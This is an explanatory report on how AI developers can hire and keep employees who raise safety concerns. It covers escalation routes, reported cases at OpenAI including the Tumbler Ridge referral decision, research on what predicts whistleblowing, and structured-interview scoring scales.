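# Hiring and keeping staff who raise safety concerns at AI developers

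## What raising a safety concern at an AI developer involves

AI developers, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train large AI models. They test their own models for danger and keep many of the results private, so an employee is often the first person able to notice that a model could do harm, that a system is easy to break into, or that a release is premature. Raising a safety concern means reporting such a problem to someone who can act on it. A developer that wants to hear of danger in time has to hire people who will speak up and avoid driving them out.

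Workplace researchers use *voice* to mean telling people at work about a problem or an idea when one could have kept quiet, and *silence* to mean knowingly keeping a concern from people who could act on it. Both follow widely used definitions, which *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare* (Lainidi, Jendeby and colleagues, 2023) traces to Morrison for voice and to Pinder and Harlos for silence. An engineer who never noticed a fault is not silent in this sense, and her case needs a different remedy. An engineer who noticed it but complained only to a friend with no authority is silent. Lainidi and colleagues point out that a person can also do both at once, by speaking up on one matter while holding back on another, or by making a bland remark when she has a real complaint.

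*Escalation* is taking a concern to someone with more authority, especially when the first answer does not settle it. *Whistleblowing* is disclosing wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the organisation. *Retaliation* is harming a person's job or standing because they raised a concern.

These terms are more useful for sorting cases than for measuring people. Lainidi and colleagues reviewed 76 studies covering about 122,000 health workers and found no common theory and no agreed way to measure voice or silence. They also call for more research on whether the same factors lead people to speak up about safety and about work in general. This matters to employers because a candidate who makes many suggestions about the product may still keep quiet about a danger.

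### What staff see that outsiders cannot

The public knows about a developer's practices mostly from what the developer discloses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, cites an index that scored 14 major developers in 2024 on how much they published. The average was 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about what the developer does to reduce them. Those scores are now two years old, but much of what developers don't publish concerns things that only staff are in a position to see.

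Test results are the clearest example. Evaluators, the employees who test a model for dangerous abilities before release, know how long the testing lasted and what went wrong, while the public mostly sees just the conclusion. Bommasani and colleagues warn that readers may take such tests as assurances of safety when it is unclear how rigorous they were. An evaluator might know, for example, that a reassuring score came from two days of rushed testing, which makes it weaker evidence that the model is safe.

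Staff who run training see odd behaviour in the logs while a model is still changing, long before any customer could. They also see design choices. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, three OpenAI safety researchers had raised concerns inside the company about possible new model designs that could speed up progress while making the systems harder to understand or control. OpenAI guards those designs closely, so almost nobody outside the company could have raised those concerns.

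In November 2026, five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that staff had warned OpenAI's executives and board about lax internal security, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. Much of the company's code sat in one shared store, where employees with access could read technical details of projects unrelated to their own work, and researchers often changed internal testing tools without a rigorous security check on each change. OpenAI replied that its most sensitive projects sit in separate, restricted systems and that the shared store does not hold the numerical parameters that make its models work, but outsiders have little means of deciding between the two accounts.

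Some safety concerns are about release decisions. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, California's AI safety law, when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The people present when a release is decided know which objections came up and how the company answered them, and many of those people are managers. Managers have to raise the concerns they have themselves and also pass upward the ones others bring them. If a manager drops a concern, the effect is the same as if the staff below had never raised it.

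### Four steps

Raising a safety concern involves noticing a problem, judging that it matters, telling someone who can act on it, and persisting or going higher if the answer is inadequate. Suppose an evaluator is testing whether a model will help with biological weapons. She notices that the test ran with an extra filter that the customers' version will not have, and judges that without it the model might cross the company's own limit for release. She tells the person in charge of the release, not only a colleague. He says the team will look into it after launch. That does not address her concern, which is about what happens at launch, so she asks who decided this and takes the matter to the committee that reviews risk.

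If any one of the four steps fails, the concern doesn't get through. Assuming each step has an 80% chance of success and the steps are independent, a danger gets through all four only about 41% of the time (0.8^4). These inputs are illustrative, but a company whose people are fairly good at every step can still miss more than half of what it needs to hear.

The fourth step is the easiest for an employer to overlook, because it looks like being difficult. Experience in medicine suggests that it is often needed. According to Lainidi and colleagues, inquiries into failures of care have shown that organisations frequently did not act on concerns their staff had voiced until a disaster came, even though someone had already taken the first three steps.

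### Willingness and ability

A person needs both willingness and ability to get through all four steps. Willingness is the motive and courage to accept an awkward meeting or damage to their career because they care about the outcome. Ability is technical judgement, knowledge of the routes for raising concerns, standing, and skill in making a case. Noticing and judging depend mostly on technical judgement. Telling takes some courage and some idea of whom to tell. Persisting takes nearly all of these qualities, especially standing, because a new hire who objects a second time may not get the hearing that a respected engineer would.

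A lack of willingness to raise concerns causes different problems from a lack of ability. People who are willing but unable raise concerns they can't defend when first questioned, or take a valid concern to someone with no power to act on it. Those who are able but unwilling understand the danger and say nothing. A company can teach staff in an afternoon where to take concerns, and can give them standing by including them in release meetings, but it is much less clear that it can teach motivation. Silence doesn't prove that someone lacks motivation, since pressure at work can silence a person who would speak up elsewhere.

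### The routes, and how confidentiality complicates them

An employee with a safety concern can first raise it with a colleague, who can check the facts but usually cannot stop anything. A manager can halt a piece of work or pass the concern up. A safety committee, if the developer has one, can look across teams and advise against a release. The last place to raise the concern inside the company is the board of directors, which can overrule the executives.

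Outside the company, a regulator can investigate and sometimes compel a developer to act, but a danger may not be an offence. Bommasani and colleagues note that many existing whistleblower protections centre on violations of the law, while a developer that releases a model against its own written safety policy may be taking a clear risk without breaking any law. The last route is the public. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an open letter, current and former staff of AI companies asked developers to set up an anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They also asked for a culture in which staff may take criticism about risks to regulators and the public. They treated the public as a fallback only for confidential information. The website AI for Less Suffering summarises their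 final principle as no retaliation against staff who publicly share such information about risks after other processes have failed.

People do not always take these steps in order, and an urgent danger may justify skipping some. But each step further outside the company means telling people who have less right to its secrets. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, the former OpenAI researcher William Saunders distinguishes three kinds of information. A risk-related concern is an argument that a system is causing harm or could. Trade secrets are details of how systems work that would let a rival copy them. Confidential information is anything about the company that is not public, including trade secrets but also internal discussions and safety measures that give no competitive edge. A person can often state a concern without revealing trade secrets.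 For example, "The company cut its testing from six weeks to one" contains nothing a rival could copy, though it is still confidential. A worry about a model's internal design is much harder to explain to an outsider without describing the design.

By October 2026, OpenAI had fired three researchers over their contact with an outside safety researcher. They say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). OpenAI told the Journal that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising concerns. The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Anthropic similarly limits what it shares with outsiders. The Hindustan Times story describes its deal to give staff of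 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's, with exceptions that include model designs. Staff may therefore find it hardest to get an outside opinion on the concerns that most need one.

Developers have reasons for this secrecy. In October 2026, police arrested an OpenAI engineer whom they accuse of hiding a recording device in a conference room meant for executives, according to Mediafax. A developer cannot let staff share any concern with anyone they trust, but it can tell them in advance which outsiders they may talk to and about what.

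### Two errors

A person can go wrong by staying silent about a real danger or by repeatedly raising concerns that are trivial or settled. A concern is settled only when someone with the authority to decide has reviewed the evidence and given reasons that address it, and nothing new has come up since.

When the danger is grave, staying silent is worse than raising a false alarm, but false alarms also do harm. They take up the time of the few people who can act, lead them to read later concerns less carefully, and damage the credibility the speaker will need next time. Urging everyone to speak up more reduces silence but adds false alarms, and urging restraint does the reverse. Only better judgement reduces both, so employers need to hire for judgement as well as courage.

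### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, six of them at the local school, and then herself. Later that month, The Wall Street Journal published *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), which concerned her use of ChatGPT in June 2025. The danger came from a user rather than from a model's behaviour, but the steps in raising a concern are the same.

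An automated system flagged the account after Van Rootselaar had described scenes of gun violence over several days, and people then reviewed it. About a dozen staff debated what to do. Some thought the writing pointed to possible violence in the real world and urged leaders to alert the Canadian police. The Wall Street Journal reported that the leaders decided against it, although an April summary in Fortune (2026) says the staff themselves made that decision. OpenAI banned the account and said that the activity had not met its rule for a referral, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. The company told the Journal that it also weighs users' privacy and the distress that needless police involvement can cause.

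Hindsight can make the decision not to call the police look easier than it was. Suppose, for illustration only, that reviewers see 1,000 alarming accounts, two of which belong to people who will attack someone, and that they flag 90% of the dangerous accounts and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. They would send the police about 52 names, about 50 of them belonging to harmless people. Lawyers for the victims' families allege that OpenAI kept quiet for a reason of this kind, because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands", as quoted in Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting*. But the police knew things the reviewers didn't. Officers had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over her mental health and had temporarily removed guns from it. Someone who could read the chats alongside that history was better placed to judge the risk than anyone at OpenAI,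 which is a strong argument for the staff who wanted to call the police.

OpenAI has since accepted their conclusion. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible to cover users who never mention a target, a means or a time, and that it would refer the same account if it found it today. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised to the town in April.

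Who turned the staff down is still disputed. Lawsuits filed in September allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled the investigators (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). One complaint makes the claim "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it but has no direct knowledge of it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies it. He says that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that neither the head of global affairs nor public relations played any part in the original decision. Outsiders cannot fully check the decision itself. British Columbia says OpenAI refused to show it the chats (Narcity, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*), although a journalist has published some of them (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler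 Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

Very little is public about the fourth step. The Journal's account of the debate ends with the leaders' decision and mentions nobody who went back to them or went higher. There was at least one natural occasion to do so, when OpenAI began working on new criteria. O'Leary dates that work to "several months" before her letter, so some of it came before the shooting, and she does not mention anyone going back over the cases that OpenAI had declined under the old rule. Once the rule began to change, a reviewer who had lost the argument in June could have asked to reopen the file without just repeating the earlier concern, because the reason for the refusal had changed.

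## Whether past conduct and personality predict who speaks up

Job candidates' predictions about whether they would raise a safety concern are unreliable, because far more people expect to report wrongdoing than actually report it. Personality tests are weak predictors of who speaks up, at best. Concern for people outside one's own group is a somewhat better predictor. Past conduct is probably the best guide available, but the case for it rests more on reasoning than on direct evidence, and one episode at a former employer reveals less than it seems to.

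### What people expect of themselves

Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012), in *To defy or not to defy*, gave 149 students at VU University Amsterdam a chance to report misconduct without telling them this was the experiment's purpose. A stern, formally dressed experimenter asked each student to name a few fellow students. He then described a study in Rome in which six people had spent time unable to see or hear. All six had panicked, some had hallucinated, and when two asked to stop, the researchers had carried on. He said he wanted to repeat the study in Amsterdam, and asked the student to write an enthusiastic message persuading the people she had named to take part, without mentioning the ill effects. He left her alone for seven minutes in a room with a computer, a mailbox and a stack of forms she could use to report the study anonymously to the university's research committee.

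Of the 149 students, 114 (77%) wrote the message, 21 (14%) refused and did nothing further, and 14 (9%) reported the study. Allowing for chance, the true rate of reporting among such students could be anywhere from about 6% to 15%. The researchers also described the set-up in detail to 138 other students at the same university and asked what they would do. Almost 65% said they would report it and under 4% said they would write the message. They predicted that 37% of average students would report it, about four times the rate in the laboratory.

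The students who reported risked little, since the form was anonymous and they could leave at any time. An employee who takes a concern over her manager's head risks much more. But the students had known about the problem for only a few minutes and had no expertise in it, so the 9% reporting rate is not an estimate of how many engineers would report a danger. Responses also vary a great deal with the situation. In an earlier experiment, *Defying unjust authority* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2010), participants were ordered to make increasingly hostile comments to someone who kept failing at a task, and only 30% obeyed.

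Nine of the 14 students who reported the study had written the message first, so they seemed obedient to the experimenter. Most of the 21 who refused seemed to make up their minds in the first room and then lose interest in what was around them. The researchers suggest that these students may not have realised they could do anything more. People who only refuse avoid taking part, but they don't alert anyone with the power to stop the study. An employer looking for open defiance would have picked the refusers and missed most of the students who told the committee.

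People also rate themselves above their colleagues in ordinary workplaces. Hilverda, van Gils and de Graaff (2018), in *Confronting Co-workers*, surveyed 374 employees of the Dutch defence ministry. On a seven-point scale, respondents rated their own readiness to confront a misbehaving co-worker at 5.3 on average, and how often the people around them did so at 3.7. The two questions differ, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the survey is unlikely to have reached only outspoken employees.

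### Whether stated intentions at least rank people correctly

Overconfidence would not matter much to an employer if everyone were overconfident by the same amount, because the candidates who most firmly said they would report a danger would still be the most likely to do it. The Amsterdam experiment can't show whether people who are more sure they would report are more likely to do so, because one group of students made the predictions and a different group faced the choice.

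In a meta-analysis titled *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples totalling 18,781 people. They found that characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to the intention to blow the whistle than to whistleblowing itself. An employer who selects for a trait because it is linked to the intention to report should therefore expect a weaker link with actual reporting. However, the comparison is imperfect. Oelrich (2021) notes in *Intention without action?* that Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran could not find data on both intention and action for several characteristics, and that their samples came from studies with different designs.

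*The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) reports that people who score high on a test of moral reasoning are more willing to blow the whistle when researchers ask about an imaginary case. But in a 1991 field experiment by Miceli, Dozier and Near, which recorded what people did, high scorers were less likely to report. One experiment is not enough to conclude that skill in moral argument makes people less likely to report, but it is a good reason not to hire for that skill.

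Oelrich tried to compare intention and action in a single survey of 1,416 employees of companies in China, Germany and Russia. He asked whether they had ever suspected a serious economic crime at their current company. Nearly one in five had, and he asked them whether they had reported it. He asked the rest to imagine such a case and say how likely they would be to report it. Each extra point of fear of retaliation, on a five-point scale, lowered the reporting score by 0.32 among people who had faced a real case, but by only 0.08 among those imagining one. Oelrich concludes that people underestimate how much fear will influence them.

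Oelrich's scoring weakens that conclusion. People with a real case scored either 1 or 5, because they had either reported or not, while people imagining a case could also choose the scores in between. Scores limited to the two extremes vary more, which makes any influence on them look larger. When Oelrich compared the real decisions with only the firmest imagined answers ("very unlikely" and "very likely"), the effects of fear were close, at −0.40 and −0.35 in that model's units, and the difference could easily be due to chance. When he included the milder answers, the imagined effect shrank to −0.10. People may well underestimate their own fear, but this survey is weaker evidence of that than its headline figures suggest.

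None of these studies compared what people said they would do with what the same people later did, so it remains open whether a well-designed hypothetical question could help rank candidates. Such a question does not help estimate how many of them will act.

### Personality and background

Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange gave their 149 students a test of six broad personality traits: honesty and humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. The obedient students, the refusers and the whistleblowers did not differ reliably on any of these traits, or in how much they cared about other people's gains when dividing rewards.

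Personality may still matter, because the study was too small to rule it out. Only 14 students reported the study, and the researchers say they would have needed more than 250 participants and better-matched tests to detect personality differences. Suppose whistleblowers were more honest than obedient students by 0.4 of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely people's scores spread), which would be a useful difference. By a rough calculation, a simple comparison of 14 people with 114 would detect it less than a third of the time. The difference would have to be twice as large for the comparison to detect it reliably, about four times in five.

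Another laboratory study, *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, did find traits that went with refusal. Volunteers worked in pairs, and one member of each pair received orders to harm the other and could refuse. People who placed less value on respect for authority refused more often (a correlation of −0.26, where 0 means no relationship and −1 or 1 a perfect one), and so did people who placed less value on purity (−0.30). With a correlation of −0.30, about 60% of the half of people who valued purity less would be in the half who refused more often, against 50% if there were no relationship. The other traits showed no relationship or an unclear one. The partners swapped roles partway through, and a person's rate of refusal correlated more strongly with that of the partner who had just had power over them (0.51) than with any trait.

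The traits also come from laboratory tests of refusal, and disliking authority is not obviously what an employer wants in a colleague who must persuade a release committee. Justice sensitivity, meaning how strongly a person reacts to unfairness, seems more suitable. Dungan and colleagues report that Baumert and colleagues (2013) found it predicted whether people intervened in a staged phone theft. A major strength of that experiment is that it recorded what people did. But a theft one witnesses is much easier to recognise as wrong than a test result that might be misleading, and stopping a stranger does not put one's salary at risk.

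Studies of intentions link more traits to whistleblowing, but their evidence is less certain. The review *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches* reports that honesty went with a stronger intention to blow the whistle in two studies, and dislike of risk went with a weaker one in three. In three studies, people who felt little control over what happens to them were also less inclined to report. Proactive personality, a tendency to take the initiative in changing one's surroundings, went with a stronger intention in two studies, but another study found no link between personality type and intention. Each finding rests on only a few studies, and all of them measured intentions, which personal characteristics predict more readily than actual reporting.

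Background is no better for selecting staff. Oelrich reports that Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found women and longer-serving employees more likely to have blown the whistle, but his own survey found no effect of gender, rank or length of service on real or imagined reporting. Older employees in his survey expressed stronger intentions to report, but age made no detectable difference among people who had faced a real case. Gender also made no reliable difference among the Amsterdam students. Choosing staff by sex or age would not work, and there are also legal and moral objections to it.

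### Concern for others and worries about loyalty

The largest dataset on people who faced a real decision at work about whether to speak up is a 2010 survey of US federal employees. Dungan and colleagues used it to test which of 14 measures, such as job satisfaction and fear of reprisal, were associated with reporting. Of 42,020 respondents, 3,770 said they had personally seen illegal or wasteful activity at their agency in the past year. Of these, 1,764 had told someone able to act, such as a supervisor, an inspector or a member of Congress, and 1,312 had told no one. The researchers excluded most of the rest, who had told only friends, family, co-workers or an unspecified person.

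Concern for people beyond one's own group had the largest positive effect. The survey measured it by asking how far people agreed with statements such as "Meaningful public service is important to me". Each one-point rise on the five-point scale multiplied the odds of reporting by 1.32, with the other 13 measures held constant. About 57% of the people in the comparison had reported, and a one-point rise from that starting point brings the chance of reporting to about 64%. That difference is slight when comparing two candidates, though it matters across a large workforce.

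By contrast, employees who said they would hesitate to report for fear of harming the agency's reputation, upsetting co-workers or seeming disloyal were less likely to have reported. The survey also asked the same people how likely they would be to report various kinds of wrongdoer in future, so we can compare how eight of the measures relate to intended and actual reporting. The figures show the effect of a one-point rise in each measure.

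| Measure | Intention to report (points on a five-point scale) | Having reported (odds multiplied by) |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for people beyond one's group | +0.18 | 1.32 |
| Worries about loyalty | −0.24 | 0.88 |
| Understanding what the official watchdogs do | +0.07 | 1.16 |
| Seeing the organisation as fair | no clear effect | 1.13 |
| Doubts about seriousness or proof | no clear effect | 0.83 |
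| Wanting anonymity and protection | no clear effect | 0.85 |
| Fear of reprisal | −0.08 | no clear effect |
| Caring about rewards and promotion | +0.12 | no clear effect |

Five of the eight measures are related to only one of the two outcomes. Fear of reprisal is associated with weaker intentions to report but not with less actual reporting, whereas Oelrich would lead us to expect the opposite. Neither result is secure, because the surveys asked about fear in different ways and both asked after the event. The findings on doubt about the evidence are more useful to an AI developer. People who worried that a problem was not serious enough, or that they lacked proof, were less likely to have reported one. Engineers who understand what a test result shows might therefore be more likely to speak up, though the survey did not measure technical skill.

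Three limitations weaken the main finding. Respondents described their values after they had reported or kept quiet, so someone who had stayed silent might have played down her concern for others to make sense of her own conduct. One statement in the scale was about not being afraid "to go to bat for the rights of others" even if ridiculed, which is close to a description of speaking up. Finally, 60% of the wrongdoing was waste, and only 4% of those who had seen wrongdoing named a danger to public health or safety as the most serious problem.

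Dungan and colleagues addressed the first objection by asking 150 American workers online about their values before mentioning whistleblowing. Only two of the 14 measures, concern for others and worries about loyalty, predicted how willing the workers said they were to report. The order of the questions makes after-the-fact excuses a less likely explanation, but the study measured intentions rather than actual reporting. When asked what they thought would matter most, the same workers ranked concern for others ninth and loyalty eleventh, below fear and protection from reprisal. Interviewers who share that intuition may overlook the two values with the most evidence behind them.

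"Loyalty" here means reluctance to embarrass the organisation or one's colleagues, which is what the federal survey asked about. An employer should not conclude that committed staff are a danger, because a person can care deeply about a company's mission and still be willing to embarrass it. *Prenatal exposure to testosterone (2D:4D) and social hierarchy together predict voice behavior* (Bijleveld and Baalbergen, 2017) cites earlier research in which committed and conscientious employees spoke up more. However, a developer that praises candidates for never openly disagreeing with their organisation or colleagues is probably selecting against people who would raise safety concerns.

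In the federal data, how fair employees thought the organisation was and how well it had taught them to report wrongdoing predicted whether those who reported went outside the agency. Concern for others and worries about loyalty did not reliably predict this. The data therefore give little support to another fear some employers may have, that people with strong principles will take every concern to the press.

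### Suggestions and warnings

Researchers distinguish promotive voice, which proposes an improvement, from prohibitive voice, which warns of harm. Raising a safety concern is usually prohibitive. It implies that somebody has made a mistake or is about to, so it is more likely to offend than proposing an improvement.

A quality that encourages employees to make suggestions may do less to encourage warnings. In the four studies in *Implicit theories of leadership malleability*, Zhang and Haselhuhn (2026) found that employees speak up more when they believe leaders can learn and change, because they then expect speaking up to achieve something. The relationship was stronger for suggestions than for warnings.

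Readiness to give warnings also may not carry over from one setting to another. Bijleveld and Baalbergen asked 71 employees of a large Dutch financial institution how readily they pointed out problems, once about their own team and once about the rest of the organisation. The correlation between the answers was 0.42, so one accounts for only about 18% of the variation in the other. Higher-ranking employees said they spoke up more about the organisation, with a correlation of 0.28, but rank made no difference within the team. A researcher who freely corrects colleagues on her own team might still say nothing about lax security in another department, particularly if she is junior.

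### How these studies can mislead

Most of this research depends on self-reports. The 76 healthcare studies that Lainidi and colleagues reviewed relied heavily on them, usually gathered in a single survey. People are more likely to remember the times they spoke up than the times they looked away. They also can't report a silence if they persuaded themselves at the time that there was nothing to raise.

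A subtler problem is that the same questionnaire often measures both the trait and the conduct. In the survey of Dutch defence staff, employees who felt capable of confronting a co-worker and thought others expected it of them also said they intended to do it. But a respondent who likes to think well of herself will rate herself as both capable and willing, so her two answers will match even if neither is true. Hilverda and colleagues ran a statistical check for this and found no sign that a single common factor dominated the answers, but the check would miss a milder bias. Ratings from colleagues, or a record of what people did, would be more convincing.

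Findings from small samples may be flukes. In Bijleveld and Baalbergen's study of bankers, the main result, based on 71 people, was that low-ranking employees with a certain ratio between the lengths of two fingers spoke up less about problems in the wider organisation. The result did not hold for problems in the team, and the researchers themselves urge caution about it. Employers should not select staff by finger length, and the same caution applies to traits that sound more respectable but have equally weak evidence.

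Counting papers can also make the evidence look broader than it is. *What Makes You a Whistleblower?* appears to draw on the same federal survey as the analysis by Dungan and colleagues. Both report 34,463 employees who had seen no wrongdoing, and the wording of the survey question matches. If their results agree, that is a useful check on the analysis, but it isn't evidence from a second group of people.

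Famous whistleblowers are a poor sample for learning which qualities lead people to speak up. Researchers who start from them cannot tell which qualities made the difference, because they have no comparison with colleagues who saw the same thing and said nothing. Known whistleblowers have also often been dismissed or harassed, and if they now seem stubborn or distrustful, that treatment may be the cause. They are also hard to find. Oelrich reports that Park and Lewis needed four years to identify and contact 127 of them.

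Famous whistleblowing cases are unusual. Of the 1,764 federal employees who reported wrongdoing, 1,405 did so only within their agency, and another 272 reported it both inside and outside. The remaining 87, or about 5%, used only outside channels, which included unions and official watchdogs as well as the press. An employer who pictures a public whistleblower is thinking of a small minority, mostly people whose concern the organisation failed to settle. The employees most worth hiring are those whose warnings lead to quiet corrections, and they don't appear in the newspapers.

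None of these samples came from an AI developer. The participants were students, civil servants, bankers, soldiers, nurses and company employees, and most of the wrongdoing was fraud, waste or misconduct. Fraud usually breaks a known rule, but an AI researcher may have to raise a danger that breaks no rule and that respected colleagues consider remote. Doing so probably takes more judgement and is easier to talk oneself out of.

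### What past conduct can show

Self-description is unreliable and traits are weak predictors, so a candidate's past conduct looks more promising. A person who once took a concern over a manager's head has accepted real consequences for speaking up and has completed all four steps, from noticing to persisting, which no personality test examines together.

Past behaviour is a good guide when people do something often and in the same surroundings. An employee who has arrived late on most mornings this year will probably be late tomorrow, because her habits and commute are the same. Escalating a safety concern, by contrast, is rare, and a person who changes employer no longer has the manager, colleagues and standing that shaped what she did before.

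The federal survey suggests that occasions to raise a serious safety concern are rare. About 10% of respondents had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the past year, and 4% of that group named a danger to public health or safety as the most serious case, or about 4 in every 1,000 respondents. If the chance were the same every year and for everyone, only about 4% of people would encounter such a case in ten years of work. That assumption is crude, since dangers cluster in certain workplaces, and an AI evaluator whose job is to look for danger will have many more occasions than a civil servant. But a candidate who has never escalated a serious safety concern may never have had one to escalate, and an employer who rejects her for that favors candidates who happened to work in more dangerous places.

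If a candidate has had an occasion to report a serious danger, what she did that one time is still weak evidence of what she would do next time. An employer learns much more from a pattern across several occasions. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all candidates would report a serious danger 60% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. Without any information about a candidate, the employer should expect her to report the next danger 40% of the time. If she reported one in the past, the chance that she belongs to the more outspoken half rises from 50% to 75%, and the expected rate rises to 50%. If she kept quiet, the expected rate falls to about 33%. If she reported dangers on three out of three occasions, it rises to about 59%.

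This suggests also looking at smaller and more frequent acts, such as objecting to a flawed experiment, asking for a delay, or admitting a mistake before anyone else found it. Nearly every candidate has had chances to do these things, so these acts can show a pattern. But they carry less risk, and the Dutch bankers' answers are a reason not to assume that someone who speaks up in one situation will do so in another. The most informative episodes are probably those in between, where the person stood to lose something and the first response to their concern was unsatisfactory.

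The circumstances of a candidate's past conduct need as much attention as the conduct itself. Federal employees who thought their organisation was fair, and who understood what the official watchdogs do, were more likely to have reported wrongdoing. A candidate may have spoken up at her last company largely because she had a sympathetic manager or ten years of good standing, and she will have neither on her first day in a new job. Someone who stayed silent as a junior employee on a temporary contract may have judged the risks accurately, and might speak up in a secure job with access to the board.

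Park and Lewis found, according to Oelrich, that the bad consequences whistleblowers felt they had suffered affected whether they intended to report again. This makes some of the strongest evidence of courage hard to interpret. A candidate who lost her job for raising a concern has shown courage, but she may also have good reason not to raise another.

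## How to test for it in interviews, exercises and references

An employer learns most about whether a candidate will raise safety concerns by asking about a real disagreement, probing for details and scoring the answer on a written scale. The employer can then check the interview results with an exercise and well-planned references. The research behind these methods concerns job performance and general helpfulness at work, and none of the studies below recorded whether employees later warned anyone of a danger, so the methods should improve an employer's choices only modestly.

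### Collecting real incidents

Designing these tests starts with existing staff. *The critical incident technique* (Flanagan, 1954) sets out a method in which people who know a job describe particular occasions when someone did it well or badly. An account of what one evaluator did when she found a mistake in a test is much more useful to an interviewer than staff agreeing that a good evaluator has integrity, which gives the interviewer nothing to look for.

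Surgeons have used the method for a similar purpose. *Development and Evaluation of the NOTSS Behaviour Rating System* (Yule, Flin and colleagues, 2009) describes interviews with 27 consultant surgeons about memorable incidents in the operating theatre. The aim was to identify the non-technical skills surgeons rely on there.

An AI developer might ask 15 or 20 staff for two incidents each, one in which somebody raised a concern well and one in which somebody raised it badly or kept quiet. For each incident, the interviewer writes down what that person knew at the time, what she did and what happened next. Many of the incidents will involve managers, so the interviewer should be from outside the interviewee's chain of command. People tend to remember recent and dramatic events, so it helps to ask specifically about warnings that led to a small correction and doubts that nobody voiced.

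The US Office of Personnel Management's *Structured Interviews* (2008) explains how to turn such material into an interview. It recommends having about six or seven experienced, high-performing employees or supervisors write questions about past behaviour. But if a company has rewarded silence, its high performers may be the people who kept quiet, and they will write a rating scale that favours candidates like themselves. The group should therefore include somebody who has raised an unwelcome concern.

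When experts turn incidents into hypothetical questions, OPM has a second group read each incident and say which quality it illustrates, and the employer drops any that the group cannot link clearly to one quality. The second reading is worth copying because it shows whether an incident that seemed to be about courage looks to others like bad temper. But dropping every incident that shows more than one quality would discard some of the best cases, since a person who persists well has usually judged the danger well too. Those incidents can still be used in the scoring scale.

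### A five-point scale

For each question, OPM asks the experts to write down separately how real employees at each level would answer. They then compare notes and keep the examples they agree on. OPM's own five-level scale ranks people by how difficult a situation they can handle and how much guidance they need. That fits raising a concern poorly, because a person may need no guidance at all and still say nothing. A better scale follows how far the person took the concern:

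| Score | What the candidate did |
|---|---|
| 1 | Saw a problem and did nothing, or complained only to people who could not act on it |
| 2 | Hinted at the problem and dropped it at the first sign of annoyance, or kept pressing a point that someone with authority had already answered |
| 3 | Told the person responsible plainly, with evidence, but accepted a reply that did not address the concern |
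| 4 | Saw that the reply did not address the concern and went back with better evidence or a sharper question |
| 5 | Took the unsettled concern to someone with more authority, was open about what was uncertain, and stopped once that person had given reasons that dealt with the evidence |

The second level of the scale includes people who never let a matter rest. Otherwise, stubborn candidates would score well and the employer would hire people who raise false alarms.

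The score doesn't reflect whether the candidate turned out to be right or got her way, because both depend partly on luck. If the first person she told fixed the problem, she had no reason to persist, so the episode can't be scored and the interviewer should ask about another one instead of giving her a 3.

### How well the common tools predict job performance

In a *structured interview*, interviewers ask every candidate the same questions and score the answers on the same written scale. A *past-behaviour question* asks what the candidate did in a real situation, and a *situational question* asks what she would do in an imaginary one. A *written judgement test* describes a situation and offers a choice of responses. In a *work sample*, the candidate does a piece of the job. An *integrity test* is a questionnaire meant to screen out dishonest staff.

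Researchers compare such tools by their *validity*, the correlation between candidates' scores and what they later do, which runs from 0 (no use) to 1 (perfect). *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) recalculated the figures for the main tools and concluded that the tools remain useful but predict considerably less than psychologists had thought. The table gives these estimates as reported in a follow-up article, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). By these estimates, the true validity should be above the figure in the last column in about nine workplaces out of ten.

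| Tool | Average validity for job performance | Validity in nine workplaces out of ten is above |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .42 | .18 |
| Work sample | .33 | .21 |
| Integrity test | .31 | .05 |
| Written judgement test | .26 | .11 to .13 |
| Unstructured interview | .19 | −.01 |

Newer data changed the estimates for some tools. For others, the older figures were too high because of a faulty correction. An employer sees later performance only for the people it hired, whose test scores vary less than those of all applicants, and this makes a test look less predictive than it is. Researchers therefore adjusted the correlations upwards. They took the size of the adjustment from studies that followed applicants, but about 80% of the studies had tested people already in the job, where the problem is usually small. As a result, they often overcorrected by a large amount. In the revised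 list, work samples fell from .54 to .33 and structured interviews ranked first.

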